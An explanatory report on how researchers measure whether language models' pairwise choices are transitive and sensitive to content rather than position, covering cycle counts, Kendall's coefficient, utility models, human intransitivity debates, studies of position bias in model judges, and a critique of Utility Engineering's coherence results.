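# Measuring Consistency and Content-Sensitivity in Language Model Preferences

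## How pairwise choices are turned into a measure of consistency

People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which patient is more urgent, which job applicant is stronger, or which of two wrongs is worse. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether a model's answers fit together the way a person's preferences would. In the standard test, which comes from psychology and economics, researchers make the model choose between two options, repeat this for many pairs, and check whether a single ranking from best to worst could reproduce its choices.

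The test relies on transitivity, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a model picks A over B, B over C and then C over A, no ranking can describe its choices. Choices that do form a ranking may not mean that the model has something like values. Random variation can also hide a ranking that exists, and models often favour the option in a certain position in the prompt, regardless of its content.

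### Forced choices, triples and cycles

A forced choice is a question that shows a model two options and requires it to pick one. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used a typical format in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. Their prompt contained two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, numbered 1 and 2, and told the model to reply only with the number of the morally worse one. Because the model cannot answer "about the same", it must pick one even if it has no preference, which economists call indifference. Something other than preference then determines its choice.

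A set of three options, called a triple, contains three pairs. Each pair has two possible winners, so a triple has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible results.

| A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | ranking A, B, C |
| A | C | A | ranking A, C, B |
| A | C | C | ranking C, A, B |
| B | B | A | ranking B, A, C |
| B | B | C | ranking B, C, A |
| B | C | C | ranking C, B, A |
| A | B | C | cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A |
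| B | C | A | cycle: A over C, C over B, B over A |

As Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) point out in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, six of the eight possible results give one option two wins, another one win and the third none. In the other two results, each option wins once, which forms a cycle. If a coin flip decides every pair, all eight results are equally likely, so a cycle comes up 25% of the time. Biologists use the same baseline. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* tested whether female fish ordered three males transitively more often than the 6 times in 8 expected by chance.

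The cycle rate is the share of tested triples whose choices form a cycle. Longer cycles don't need a separate count because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) note in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*. Suppose the chooser picks A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. If it also picks C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it picks A over C, then A, C and D do. A set of forced choices with no cyclic triple is therefore a ranking.

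### From a count of cycles to Kendall's coefficient

Five options, A to E, make 10 pairs and 10 triples. If a chooser picks the alphabetically earlier option in every pair except one, where it picks C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle. The other nine triples have no cycle, so the cycle rate is 10%.

We can count the cycles from each option's wins, without checking every triple. Every transitive triple has exactly one option that beats the other two, and an option with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. In the example, A, B and C win three times each, D wins once and E never wins. That makes 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 transitive triples out of ten, so the remaining one is a cycle.

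Kendall and Babington Smith introduced this count in 1940 to measure how reliable a judge was, and they put it on a scale from 0 to 1. Their coefficient of consistence, written ζ (zeta), compares the number of cycles with the largest number that n options allow:

ζ = 1 − (number of cycles) / (largest possible number of cycles)

The largest possible number of three-way cycles among n options is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. For five options the maximum is 120/24 = 5, which occurs when every option wins exactly twice, so one cycle gives ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A ζ of 1 means the choices form a perfect ranking.

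The coefficient and the cycle rate carry the same information for a fixed number of options, but they drift apart when that number changes. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, work out the conversion. With cycle rate r and an odd number of options, ζ = 1 − r × 4(n − 2)/(n + 1), which approaches 1 − 4r as n grows. The consequences are easy to miss:

| Options | Triples | Most cycles possible | Highest possible cycle rate | Average ζ if coin flips decide | ζ at a cycle rate of 10% |
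|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 21 | 1,330 | 385 | 29% | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 166,650 | 42,925 | 26% | 0.03 | 0.61 |

Coin flips give an average coefficient of 0.5 with five options, but with a hundred options 0.5 is far better than chance. The cycle rate is easier to compare with chance because coin flips give an average of 25% for any number of options. With many options, 25% is also close to the highest possible rate.

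A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, so researchers often ask about only some of them. Pokharel and colleagues show that the cycle rate among triples whose three pairs were all sampled is an unbiased estimate of the full rate, as long as the selection of pairs does not depend on the answers. If a researcher asks about a random 40% of pairs, about 6% of triples (0.4 cubed) will have all three pairs sampled, which is still some 10,000 triples for a hundred options.

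These formulas assume that the chooser must pick one option from each pair. Allowing ties creates further kinds of inconsistent triple. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties (2017)* reports that, with four options, ties raise the maximum number of inconsistent triples from 2 to 4.

The number of cycles is a fair measure of disorder among the triples but a poor measure of how many individual choices are out of order, which affects any comparison between choosers. In the five-option example, picking C over A against the alphabet produced one cycle. Picking E over A instead, and following the alphabet everywhere else, would have produced three, one each through B, C and D. Both choosers are a single pick away from a perfect ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a more extreme example with 102 numbered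 options, where one reversed pair can create a single cycle or a hundred, depending on how far apart the two options are. In 1961 the statistician Slater proposed counting the fewest picks that one must reverse to obtain a ranking, and this measure gives 1 in all of these cases.

### What a perfect ranking entitles one to say

Transitivity matters to economists because if preferences over finitely many options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them. This function u gives each option a number such that the chooser weakly prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is at least u(y). Preferences are complete if the chooser can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal. A forced choice imposes completeness because every question gets an answer, so transitivity is the only one of the two conditions that the data can violate.

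For forced choices, the function is easy to build by giving each option a score equal to its number of wins. Five options in perfect order get 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The scores 900, 12, 11, 0.5 and −3 would represent the choices equally well, because the theorem fixes only the order of the numbers. The choices therefore don't show whether the best option is twice as good as another, or far better than the second-best. The word "utility" can also mislead. *CurmElo*, a paper on building rankings from forced choices, uses it only for the representation of the choices and attaches no notion of benefit to it.

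When the condition fails, no such function exists. The usual argument that this matters in practice is the money pump. Someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and ends up with B again and less money.

The theorem puts no condition on what the preferences are about. Imagine a program that always picks the option whose text comes first alphabetically, regardless of what the options mean. Its choices are complete and transitive, so its cycle rate is zero, its ζ is 1, and a utility function represents its choices exactly. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostics likewise cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. Similarly, Wasson and colleagues treat an ordering of moral choices as necessary but not sufficient for crediting a model with weighing moral considerations, because a process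 without moral content can also produce one.

### Choices that vary

So far each pair has had one winner, but people who face the same pair twice do not always pick the same option. Psychologists therefore work with P(x, y), the probability that the chooser picks x over y. With human subjects, researchers can only estimate it by asking repeatedly. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Where the provider reveals these probabilities, a researcher can get a choice probability from a single question by taking the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" and rescaling them to add up to one, as Wasson and colleagues did.

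To get from probabilities back to scores, researchers fit a utility model, a set of scores, one per option, that predicts which option the chooser will pick. The two common ones differ in how they describe the noise. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's model, from 1927, treats the value of each option as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chooser picks whichever draw is higher. With independent draws,

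P(x, y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the better option wins 76% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives each option a positive weight w and sets

P(x, y) = wx / (wx + wy)

so that an option with three times the weight of its rival wins three times in four. In terms of the score θ = log w, the probability depends only on the difference θx − θy. A difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

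The gaps between these scores are meaningful, unlike those in the bare utility function, because a wider gap predicts a more lopsided choice. This extra information comes from the assumption about noise. The fitting procedure returns scores for any data, cyclic or not. If a chooser picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, Bradley–Terry assigns all three options the same weight and predicts 50% for every pair. Comparing the predictions with the actual choices is the only way to see the misfit.

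Transitivity can be restated for probabilities in several ways. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least one half, P(x, z) is at least one half too. Under the same condition, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least as large as the greater of the other two. A moderate version, which *Is Complexity the Problem? (2026)* sets out alongside them, requires only that it be at least as large as the smaller. Bradley–Terry satisfies the strong version, and so does Thurstone's model when all the standard deviations are equal, but Thurstone's model can violate it when they are unequal. For example, if x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 4, then x beats y 92% of the time and y beats z 60% of the time, but x beats z only 69% of the time because z varies so much. The weak version still holds in this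 case. A review by Rieskamp and colleagues, which *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* summarises, found many violations of the strong version in human data but little evidence against the weak one.

A chooser with perfectly good preferences and some noise will produce cycles. For a triple whose three answers are independent, the probability is the sum over the two ways round the circle:

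P(cycle) = P(x, y) P(y, z) P(z, x) + P(y, x) P(z, y) P(x, z)

If every choice is a coin flip, a triple of options forms a cycle with probability 1/8 + 1/8 = 25%. If the better option wins each pair with the same probability p, the probability of a cycle is p(1 − p). A chooser that picks the better option 90% of the time produces cycles in 9% of triples, and at 75% the rate is almost 19%. At 60% it is 24%, which is barely distinguishable from chance even though the options have a true ranking. Under a Bradley–Terry model with scores 2, 1 and 0, the rate is about 13%.

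These figures apply when a single answer decides each pair. If the researcher instead records the more probable option in each pair, a Bradley–Terry chooser with distinct scores produces no cycles. The same chooser can have a cycle rate of 13% or zero depending on how the researcher picks the winner of each pair, so two published rates are comparable only if both studies picked winners the same way.

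### Half a century of argument about human cycles

Psychologists tested preferences for weak stochastic transitivity in several experiments between 1953 and 1962 and found no significant violation. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce one. He designed five gambles, a to e, in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected some people to ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose the better odds. Their preferences would then form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

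Tversky selected the eight of 18 Harvard students who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, he showed each of them all 10 pairs 20 times, randomising the left and right positions. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Tversky chose both the gambles and the students to bring out the effect, so the result shows that stable cycles can occur but not how common they are.

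Regenwetter and colleagues disputed even the first point, using the example of an invented professor. Three times a week she meets a student, who offers her a choice between two of three places, A, B and C, and she always takes the nearer one. On Mondays she teaches next to A, on Wednesdays next to B and on Fridays next to C, and her rankings on those days are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Over a term she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time and C over A two thirds of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity fails, although her preferences are transitive on each day. If the student asked her all three questions on one day, he would never see a cycle. If he asked each on a separate, randomly chosen day, he would see a cycle in a third of triples (8/27 + 1/27), compared with a quarter if she chose by coin flip.

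They propose the triangle inequality instead, P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1, which any mixture of rankings must satisfy. For the professor, the left side is exactly 1, so the test is passed. For another professor, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time, it is 1.1, so on their account only this second professor's rationality is open to question. When they applied the test to Tversky's data and to many other human and animal studies, they found violations about as often as statistical error alone would produce.

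Birnbaum (2021) argues in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* that this test also misleads. Suppose a person has one fixed ranking but answers wrongly by mistake on 10% of the questions about X and Y, 10% of those about Y and Z, and 30% of those about X and Z. The resulting choice probabilities are 90%, 90% and 70%, the same as those of the supposedly irrational second professor. The test can also miss inconsistency. Someone who spends a third of the time in one cycle, a third in the reverse cycle and a third in a proper ranking passes both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, even though their preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

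Birnbaum's remedy is to ask every question twice within a short session. He assumes that true preferences don't change during the session, so any disagreement between the two answers is due to error. If each answer has an error rate e, the two disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so an 18% disagreement rate implies errors on 10% of answers. He used this method with 22 people over 30 sessions each. Most were consistent with transitivity, 14 showed evidence of changing their true preferences over time, and 7 showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time.

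The dispute is not fully settled. *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed, while Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of his lottery task and found many individuals who violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) used response times, which tend to be longer when two options are close in value, to separate noise from preference. Among the cycles for which their method could identify the underlying preferences, 19% in one dataset and 14% in another were truly nontransitive. It seems most plausible that a minority of human cycles are real and that these cannot be identified by counting alone.

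### Position and content

With a language model, the counterpart of the professor's weekday is anything that differs from one prompt to the next, such as the wording, the labels or the order of the two options. Order has received the most attention. Position bias is a tendency to pick the option in a certain place in the prompt, regardless of its content. Tversky randomised left and right to guard against this bias in people, which keeps it from favouring any one gamble but does not remove it. A subject who always prefers x, but takes the left-hand card regardless on a fifth of trials, will choose x 90% of the time, and in the data that looks like ordinary noise.

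Content-sensitivity is the degree to which a choice changes when the meaning of the options changes and stays the same when only their presentation changes. A chooser can have this property without being transitive, and vice versa. Tversky's students paid attention to prizes and odds but still made cyclic choices. The dictionary program never produces a cycle, and its choices stay the same after an order swap, in which the researcher presents the same pair in reverse order. But its choice can flip when "a cash prize" becomes "the cash prize", even though the meaning is essentially the same. A chooser that always takes the first option ignores content altogether, and its cycle rate depends entirely on how the researcher arranged the pairs.

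## A chooser that looks only at position

A program that always returns the first of two options without reading them can produce anything from a perfect ranking of five options to the largest possible number of cycles, depending on the order of the options in each pair and how the researcher counts ties.

### One program, three designs

The simplest design shows each pair once, with the option that comes earlier in the researcher's list always placed first. A program that always picks the first option then picks A over all the others, B over C, D and E, and so on. The options win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, so there are no cycles and Kendall's coefficient is 1. The Bradley–Terry model can fit all ten answers arbitrarily closely by spreading the five scores further apart. The ranking it recovers is the order of the researcher's list. If the list were reversed, the program would look equally consistent,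 but its apparent preferences would be the opposite.

Another fixed arrangement produces the opposite result. Suppose the researcher places the five options in a circle and puts each one first against the next two, so that every option comes first twice. A chooser that looks only at position then picks each option twice, which gives the maximum of five cycles and a Kendall's coefficient of 0.

In a random-order design, the researcher flips a coin for each pair to decide which option comes first, and asks once. The flip then determines the program's answer, so the cycle rate averages 25%, the chance level. With five options, individual runs vary widely. Of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, 120 are perfect rankings, so about 12% of runs would show no cycles at all. With ten options, only about one run in ten million would show none.

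A more careful researcher uses order averaging, which means asking about each pair in both orders and combining the answers into one probability per option. The program picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, so every pair comes out at exactly 50–50. A utility model fits this perfectly too, by giving all five options the same score. The cycle rate now depends on what the researcher does with ties:

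| Treatment of a 50–50 pair | Cycle rate |
|---|---|
| Drop every triple that contains a tie | undefined, because no triples remain |
| Keep all triples, count only strict cycles | 0% |
| Give the tie to the option earlier in the list | 0%, with the list as a perfect ranking |
| Flip a coin | 25% on average |

A researcher can apply the third treatment by accident, for example with a line of code that declares A the winner whenever its probability is at least one half. Real models rarely produce exact ties, but near-ties cause a related problem. If a model picks A with a probability of 99.2% when A comes first, and B with a probability of 99.0% when B comes first, A's average is 50.1%. A researcher who records the more probable option as the winner treats this pair the same as one where A averages 95%.

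Repeating an identical question does not reveal that the program looks only at position. It gives the same answer every time, for 100% agreement, but swapping the order changes the winner of every pair, for 0% agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) make this point in *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 models as judges, meaning models that compare or grade texts. They define position bias as the distance between one position's win rate and 50%, so its maximum is 0.5. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, which means that one position won about 69% of comparisons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies, found the same gap on a smaller scale. Replaying 493 identical requests gave the same winner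 in 98.6% of cases, while swapping the order flipped 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another.

### A chooser that also reads the options

Few real models behave like this program. A more realistic chooser's picks depend on what the options say, but it also favors the one listed first. Suppose the five options are worth 1 to 5 points, and the chooser adds 1.5 points to whichever comes first, then picks the higher total.

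When the options are worth 3 and 4, whichever comes first wins. The first option gets a bonus of 1.5 points, so 3 counts as 4.5 and beats 4 if it comes first, and 4 counts as 5.5 and beats 3 if it does. Position decides all four pairs of neighbours this way (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5). In the other six of the ten pairs, the options differ by at least 2 points, which is more than the bonus, so the better option wins in either order.

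If the researcher always puts the better option first, the better option wins all ten pairs and there are no cycles. If the researcher always puts the worse option first, the option worth 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 5, while the better option wins the other six pairs. The options worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 then win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times. The formula for counting transitive triples from wins gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7. The other three of the ten triples are cycles, a rate of 30%.

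Only the three triples of consecutive options can form a cycle: 1-2-3, 2-3-4 and 3-4-5. Every other triple has an option that beats both others, or loses to both, whatever the order. In the triple 1-2-3, option 3 always beats option 1, so a cycle needs 1 to beat 2 and 2 to beat 3. With random order, each of these happens half the time, so the triple forms a cycle with probability 1/4. The same is true of the other two, so the expected number of cycles is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 out of ten triples, or 7.5%.

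| Order of presentation | Pairs won by the worse option | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better option always first | 0 | 0% |
| Random | 2 on average | 7.5% on average |
| Worse option always first | 4 | 30% |

The chooser has the same values and the same bias in every row. A researcher who tested two identical models with different arrangements could report that one was far more coherent than the other.

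Order averaging does better here. The four pairs of neighbours tie, and the better option wins each of the other six pairs. If a tie counts as half a win, the scores from best to worst are 3.5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, which matches the true order despite the ties. Averaging removes the strict cycles but introduces another inconsistency, in which options 1 and 2 tie, 2 and 3 tie, and yet 3 beats 1. This happens in the three consecutive triples out of ten, so the violation rate is 30% if such cases count and 0% if only strict cycles do.

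In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six model judges compare texts in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie. On a collection of school reading passages and another of student essays, they found no strict cycles for any judge, but between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples broke transitivity through ties. Google's small model Gemma-3-4B came close to choosing purely by position. On the reading passages, it kept its verdict after a swap in only 22% of pairs, and in all the others it picked whichever text came first. The ranking from its averaged answers still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict in 78% of pairs.

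When a list runs from best to worst, the program that chooses only by position gives the same ten answers as the chooser with real values, so consistent answers that position alone could produce are not evidence that content matters. But finding a position bias, even a strong one, doesn't prove that a model ignores content. To tell whether a model responds to content or only to position, a researcher has to vary something other than the number of questions.

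### Tests that bear on content

Swapping the order of the two options is the easiest such test. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) classifies each pair by the answers given in the two orders. A pair is content-decided if the same option wins both times, and position-decided if the same position does. All pairs are position-decided for the pure position program, compared with 40% for the mixed chooser.

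A chooser that answers at random also makes half of all pairs look position-decided. Those pairs divide evenly between "first both times" and "second both times", so the split helps to tell noise from bias. Brocai and Becker report this split. When Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on the reading passages, the first text won every time, whereas for GPT-5.4-nano it won 61% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini chose the first text in 97% of its changed verdicts on the reading passages but in only 3% on the student essays, so a bias measured on one task may point the other way on another. Opposite biases can also cancel within a single task. In one of the studies in *JEV versus LLMs*, the average position bias was only 0.003 on the probability scale, although 8.5% of pairs flipped.

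A second approach puts position into the utility model, by adding a term β to the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores:

log-odds of choosing x when x comes first = θx − θy + β

This extension is well known in sports statistics. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) traces it to Davidson and Beaver in 1977 and gives home advantage and playing white in chess as examples. For the pure position program, the fitted θ values would all be equal and β would be very large. The method requires the order to vary. In the fixed-list design, a ranking and a position effect explain the ten answers equally well, so no calculation can separate them. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues randomised the order, fitted a position term, and found large position biases in several of their 20 models.

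Order averaging alone does not fully correct for position bias, as *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows. Averaging a judge's choices over both orders gives 50–50 for two equally good texts, but it also makes the judge look less sensitive to quality. Let D be the difference between the judge's chances of picking the first and the second of two equally good texts. When two texts are close in quality, the averaged choices respond to the difference only 1 − D² times as strongly as the judge would without the bias. If a judge picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time, then D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and averaging leaves 36% of its true sensitivity. A judge that is good at telling texts apart by quality but has a strong position bias can therefore look almost indifferent.

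Adding the position term shows which judges this happened to. On Liu and colleagues' held-out test prompts, it raised the fitted sensitivity of Meta's Llama-4-Scout from 0.36 to 0.67. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is about as close as a real model comes to the program that reads nothing. It picked the first text in more than 99% of judgments when it saw the same texts in both orders, and its fitted sensitivity was zero even with the term.

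A weakness of the term is that it assumes the bias is the same size for every pair. Buchanan and Foster tested this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), where models chose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. The estimated bias of Qwen 3 8B was +0.30 on one selection of pairs and about −1 on random selections from the same pool, so the position it appeared to favor depended on which pairs were used. Reasoning before answering increased the estimated bias in three of the four models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, enough for the first of two equal options to win about 93% of the time.

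Pairs with an obvious better answer test whether a model reads the options. If one option is $10 and the other $20, a chooser that picks $20 in both orders must have processed the amounts. Buchanan and Foster built pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and position decided none of these 1,260 comparisons for any of their seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Position decided 14% of pairs when a higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% when the researchers matched the two portfolios to be equally attractive to the model. This pattern fits the mixed chooser, whose position bonus matters only when the options are close. A model that passes the easy pairs may therefore still choose by position on the close ones, which are usually the pairs that matter in a study of values.

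Researchers can isolate the habit by replacing both options with the same text or with meaningless labels, since any preference that remains must come from the presentation. The program that reads nothing gives the same answers as before. The mixed chooser picks the first option every time, which shows its bonus for that position but not how it values anything. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios, nine of twelve put on average more than 95% of the probability on one label. But after correcting for position, they found that all twelve favoured the plainly better portfolio whenever there was one.

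Their transitivity scores also stayed high, between 0.857 and 1. The score is the share of chains (A over B, B over C) in which the model also chooses A over C, so coin flips would average 0.5. A researcher who saw only the results for identical portfolios might have concluded that these models ignore the content of the options. There is a separate dispute over whether choosing by position between equal options expresses indifference.

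Rewording catches choosers that the order swap misses, such as the alphabetical program, so "content-decided" means only that position did not decide the choice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) combines the two checks by showing each pair in both orders, with several rewordings and randomised labels. When Buchanan and Foster put their portfolio question in three ways, the models favoured the plainly better portfolio each time. But the strength of Llama 3.1 8B's apparent preference depended heavily on the format. Its estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when a compact format replaced full sentences.

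### How much position decides in practice

In a study of "AI-AI bias", Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models tended to prefer the model-written text. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, and their public files include how often the models chose the first text for 27 runs. Żatuchin used these runs to work out in how many pairs position determined the choice.

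The share ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Noise alone could produce a share near the median, but it could not make models favor one position as strongly as some did. GPT-3.5 picked the first text only 11% of the time when judging GPT-4's film summaries, and Llama 3.1 70B picked it 92% of the time when judging Mixtral's product descriptions. In 18 of the 27 runs, the order of the texts significantly changed how often the model-written one won.

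Because every pair appeared in both orders, each position-decided pair gave one win to each text. The measured preference is therefore a blend:

measured share = (position-decided share × 50%) + (content-decided share × preference among those pairs)

If position decided 84% of pairs, a model that chose the model-written text in every content-decided pair would show a preference of only 58%. Żatuchin found that leaving out the position-decided pairs changed the measured share by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most. Leaving them out could also create or remove an apparent pattern. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to prefer other models' product descriptions to its own by 19.5 points, but among content-decided pairs it preferred its own by 1.9 points.

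Models' preference for model-written text survives this reanalysis, because averaging pulls every share towards 50% and cannot create a preference above it. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The paper declares a competing interest, as Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Newer models generally show smaller biases, but not always. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of 0.004, but GPT-5.4 had 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update to them should improve, and swapping the order changed the winner in 18.8% of pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra.

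The clearest evidence separating position habit from reading comes from a legal exam. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the answer options from a four-option test for Ukrainian judges but hid the questions, to see whether the options alone gave the answer away. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected by chance. But it answered A on 92% of items, and A was the correct answer on 29% of all items, so that habit alone would have scored 28.7%.

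Ovcharov then took 400 items and placed the correct option in each of the four slots in turn. If a model ignores what the options contain, its accuracy with the correct option in a given slot equals the rate at which it picks that slot. The four rates add up to 1, so the four accuracies do too, however strongly the model favors some slots. A sum above 1 means that content affects the model's choices. Likewise, if a model ignores content when choosing between two options, its chances of picking x when x comes first and when x comes second add up to 1.

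The sum was 1.085 for Amazon's Nova Pro, which Ovcharov could not distinguish from chance, and 2.009 for GPT-5.6, which had almost no preference between slots. Both position and content affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices. It picked the last slot 45% of the time and the first slot 8% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 12% with the correct option in the first slot to 65% with it in the last. But its sum was 1.427, and in all four slots it picked the correct option more often than its slot preference alone would predict. It still picked the first slot in only 9% to 10% of answers when the labels changed from Latin letters to Cyrillic letters or digits, so its avoidance of that slot depends more on position than on the label.

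## Utility Engineering: 500 outcomes and the claim of coherent values

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that language models have coherent values. The paper, written mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, came out in February 2025, and a revised version appeared at NeurIPS later that year. The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs of possible events and found that the stronger models' choices closely fit a single ranking. They concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". The strongest models they tested, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 2, date from 2024, and several generations of models have appeared since.

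### One question about 500 outcomes

The prompt presents two options as observations about the state of the world and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must answer with only "A" or "B". Each option is one of 500 short sentences. In some, the model receives a kayak, $10 or a job as a fry cook, and in others, global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. The question is which piece of news would be better, not what the model would do, and much of the later dispute depends on that difference.

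Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, roughly twice the number of comparisons an efficient sorting program needs to order 500 items. They chose the pairs adaptively. After a first round of random pairs, they fitted a utility model, then asked about pairs whose fitted scores were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They refitted the model and repeated this in batches of 500, so most of the comparisons were between outcomes with similar fitted scores. They tested the fit on a separate set of random pairs.

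Utility Engineering asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times, 10 in each order, and took the share of answers for each option as its choice probability. It then fitted Thurstone's model to the 8,965 pairs, estimating 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

Two measures summarise the result. Average confidence is the mean probability of the more popular option in each pair, so it runs from 50% to 100%. Utility model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the fitted utilities correctly predict the more popular option.

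### Cycles, confidence and fit

For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on a program that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Log probability of a cycle | −1.61 | −0.484 |

Coin flips score above 50% on confidence because 20 flips rarely split exactly 10–10. The expected share of the more common side is 58.8%, almost exactly the figure in the table.

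All three measures improve with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which Utility Engineering uses as a proxy for scale. The correlation with the exam score is 0.87 for confidence, 0.76 for accuracy and −0.79 for the logarithm of the cycle probability. The cycle probability falls below 1% for the largest models. These trends are not independent evidence, because less noise in the answers raises confidence, reduces cycles and improves predictions.

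The axis of the paper's plot of cycle probabilities is labeled in base-10 logarithms, which fits the statement about the largest models, since 1% is −2 in base 10. With that base, GPT-4o's choices form a cycle in 2.5% of triples and the coin flipper's in 33%. But coin flips should give 25%, which is −0.60 in base 10. Natural logarithms would make the mismatch worse, giving 62% for coin flips and 20% for GPT-4o.

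None of the obvious explanations works. With 1,000 sampled triples, an estimate would typically miss the true 25% by only 1.4 percentage points. Averaging the logarithms of many triples' probabilities would push the result below −0.60, not above it. The adaptive choice of pairs would probably lower it too. Once X has beaten both Y and Z, the fit places Y and Z close together, so that pair is likely to be compared next, but that triple can't be a cycle because X has already beaten both others.

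Neither version of Utility Engineering defines the cycle probability. For the calculation, the published version refers readers to an appendix that lists the study's limitations, and in the February version the same reference leads to the robustness checks. It is also unclear whether one answer or the majority of 20 decides each pair. For the same chooser, that choice can change the cycle rate from 13% to zero. If the unexplained factor is the same for both rows of data, GPT-4o still produces about one thirteenth as many cycles as coin flips do. That is a large difference, but the percentages are not comparable with those of other studies.

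### What the coin-flip baseline rules out

With order averaging, the program that always picks the first option would have an average confidence of 50%, lower than the coin flipper's. Every pair would be a tie, so accuracy would be near 50% or depend entirely on how the code handles ties. A program that chooses only by position therefore can't produce GPT-4o's results.

The average confidence of 90.3% also limits how many pairs position alone could have decided. A pair decided entirely by position contributes 50% to the average, and no pair can contribute more than 100%, so position fully decided at most 19% of the pairs. Mazeika and colleagues found that some such pairs remained even for GPT-4o, and interpret them as indifference.

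The baseline is much less useful for detecting choosers that follow some other rule. Given enough pairs, the alphabetical program would score better than GPT-4o on every measure in the table. Comparing a model with coin flips shows that its choices are not random, but it doesn't show what the model responds to.

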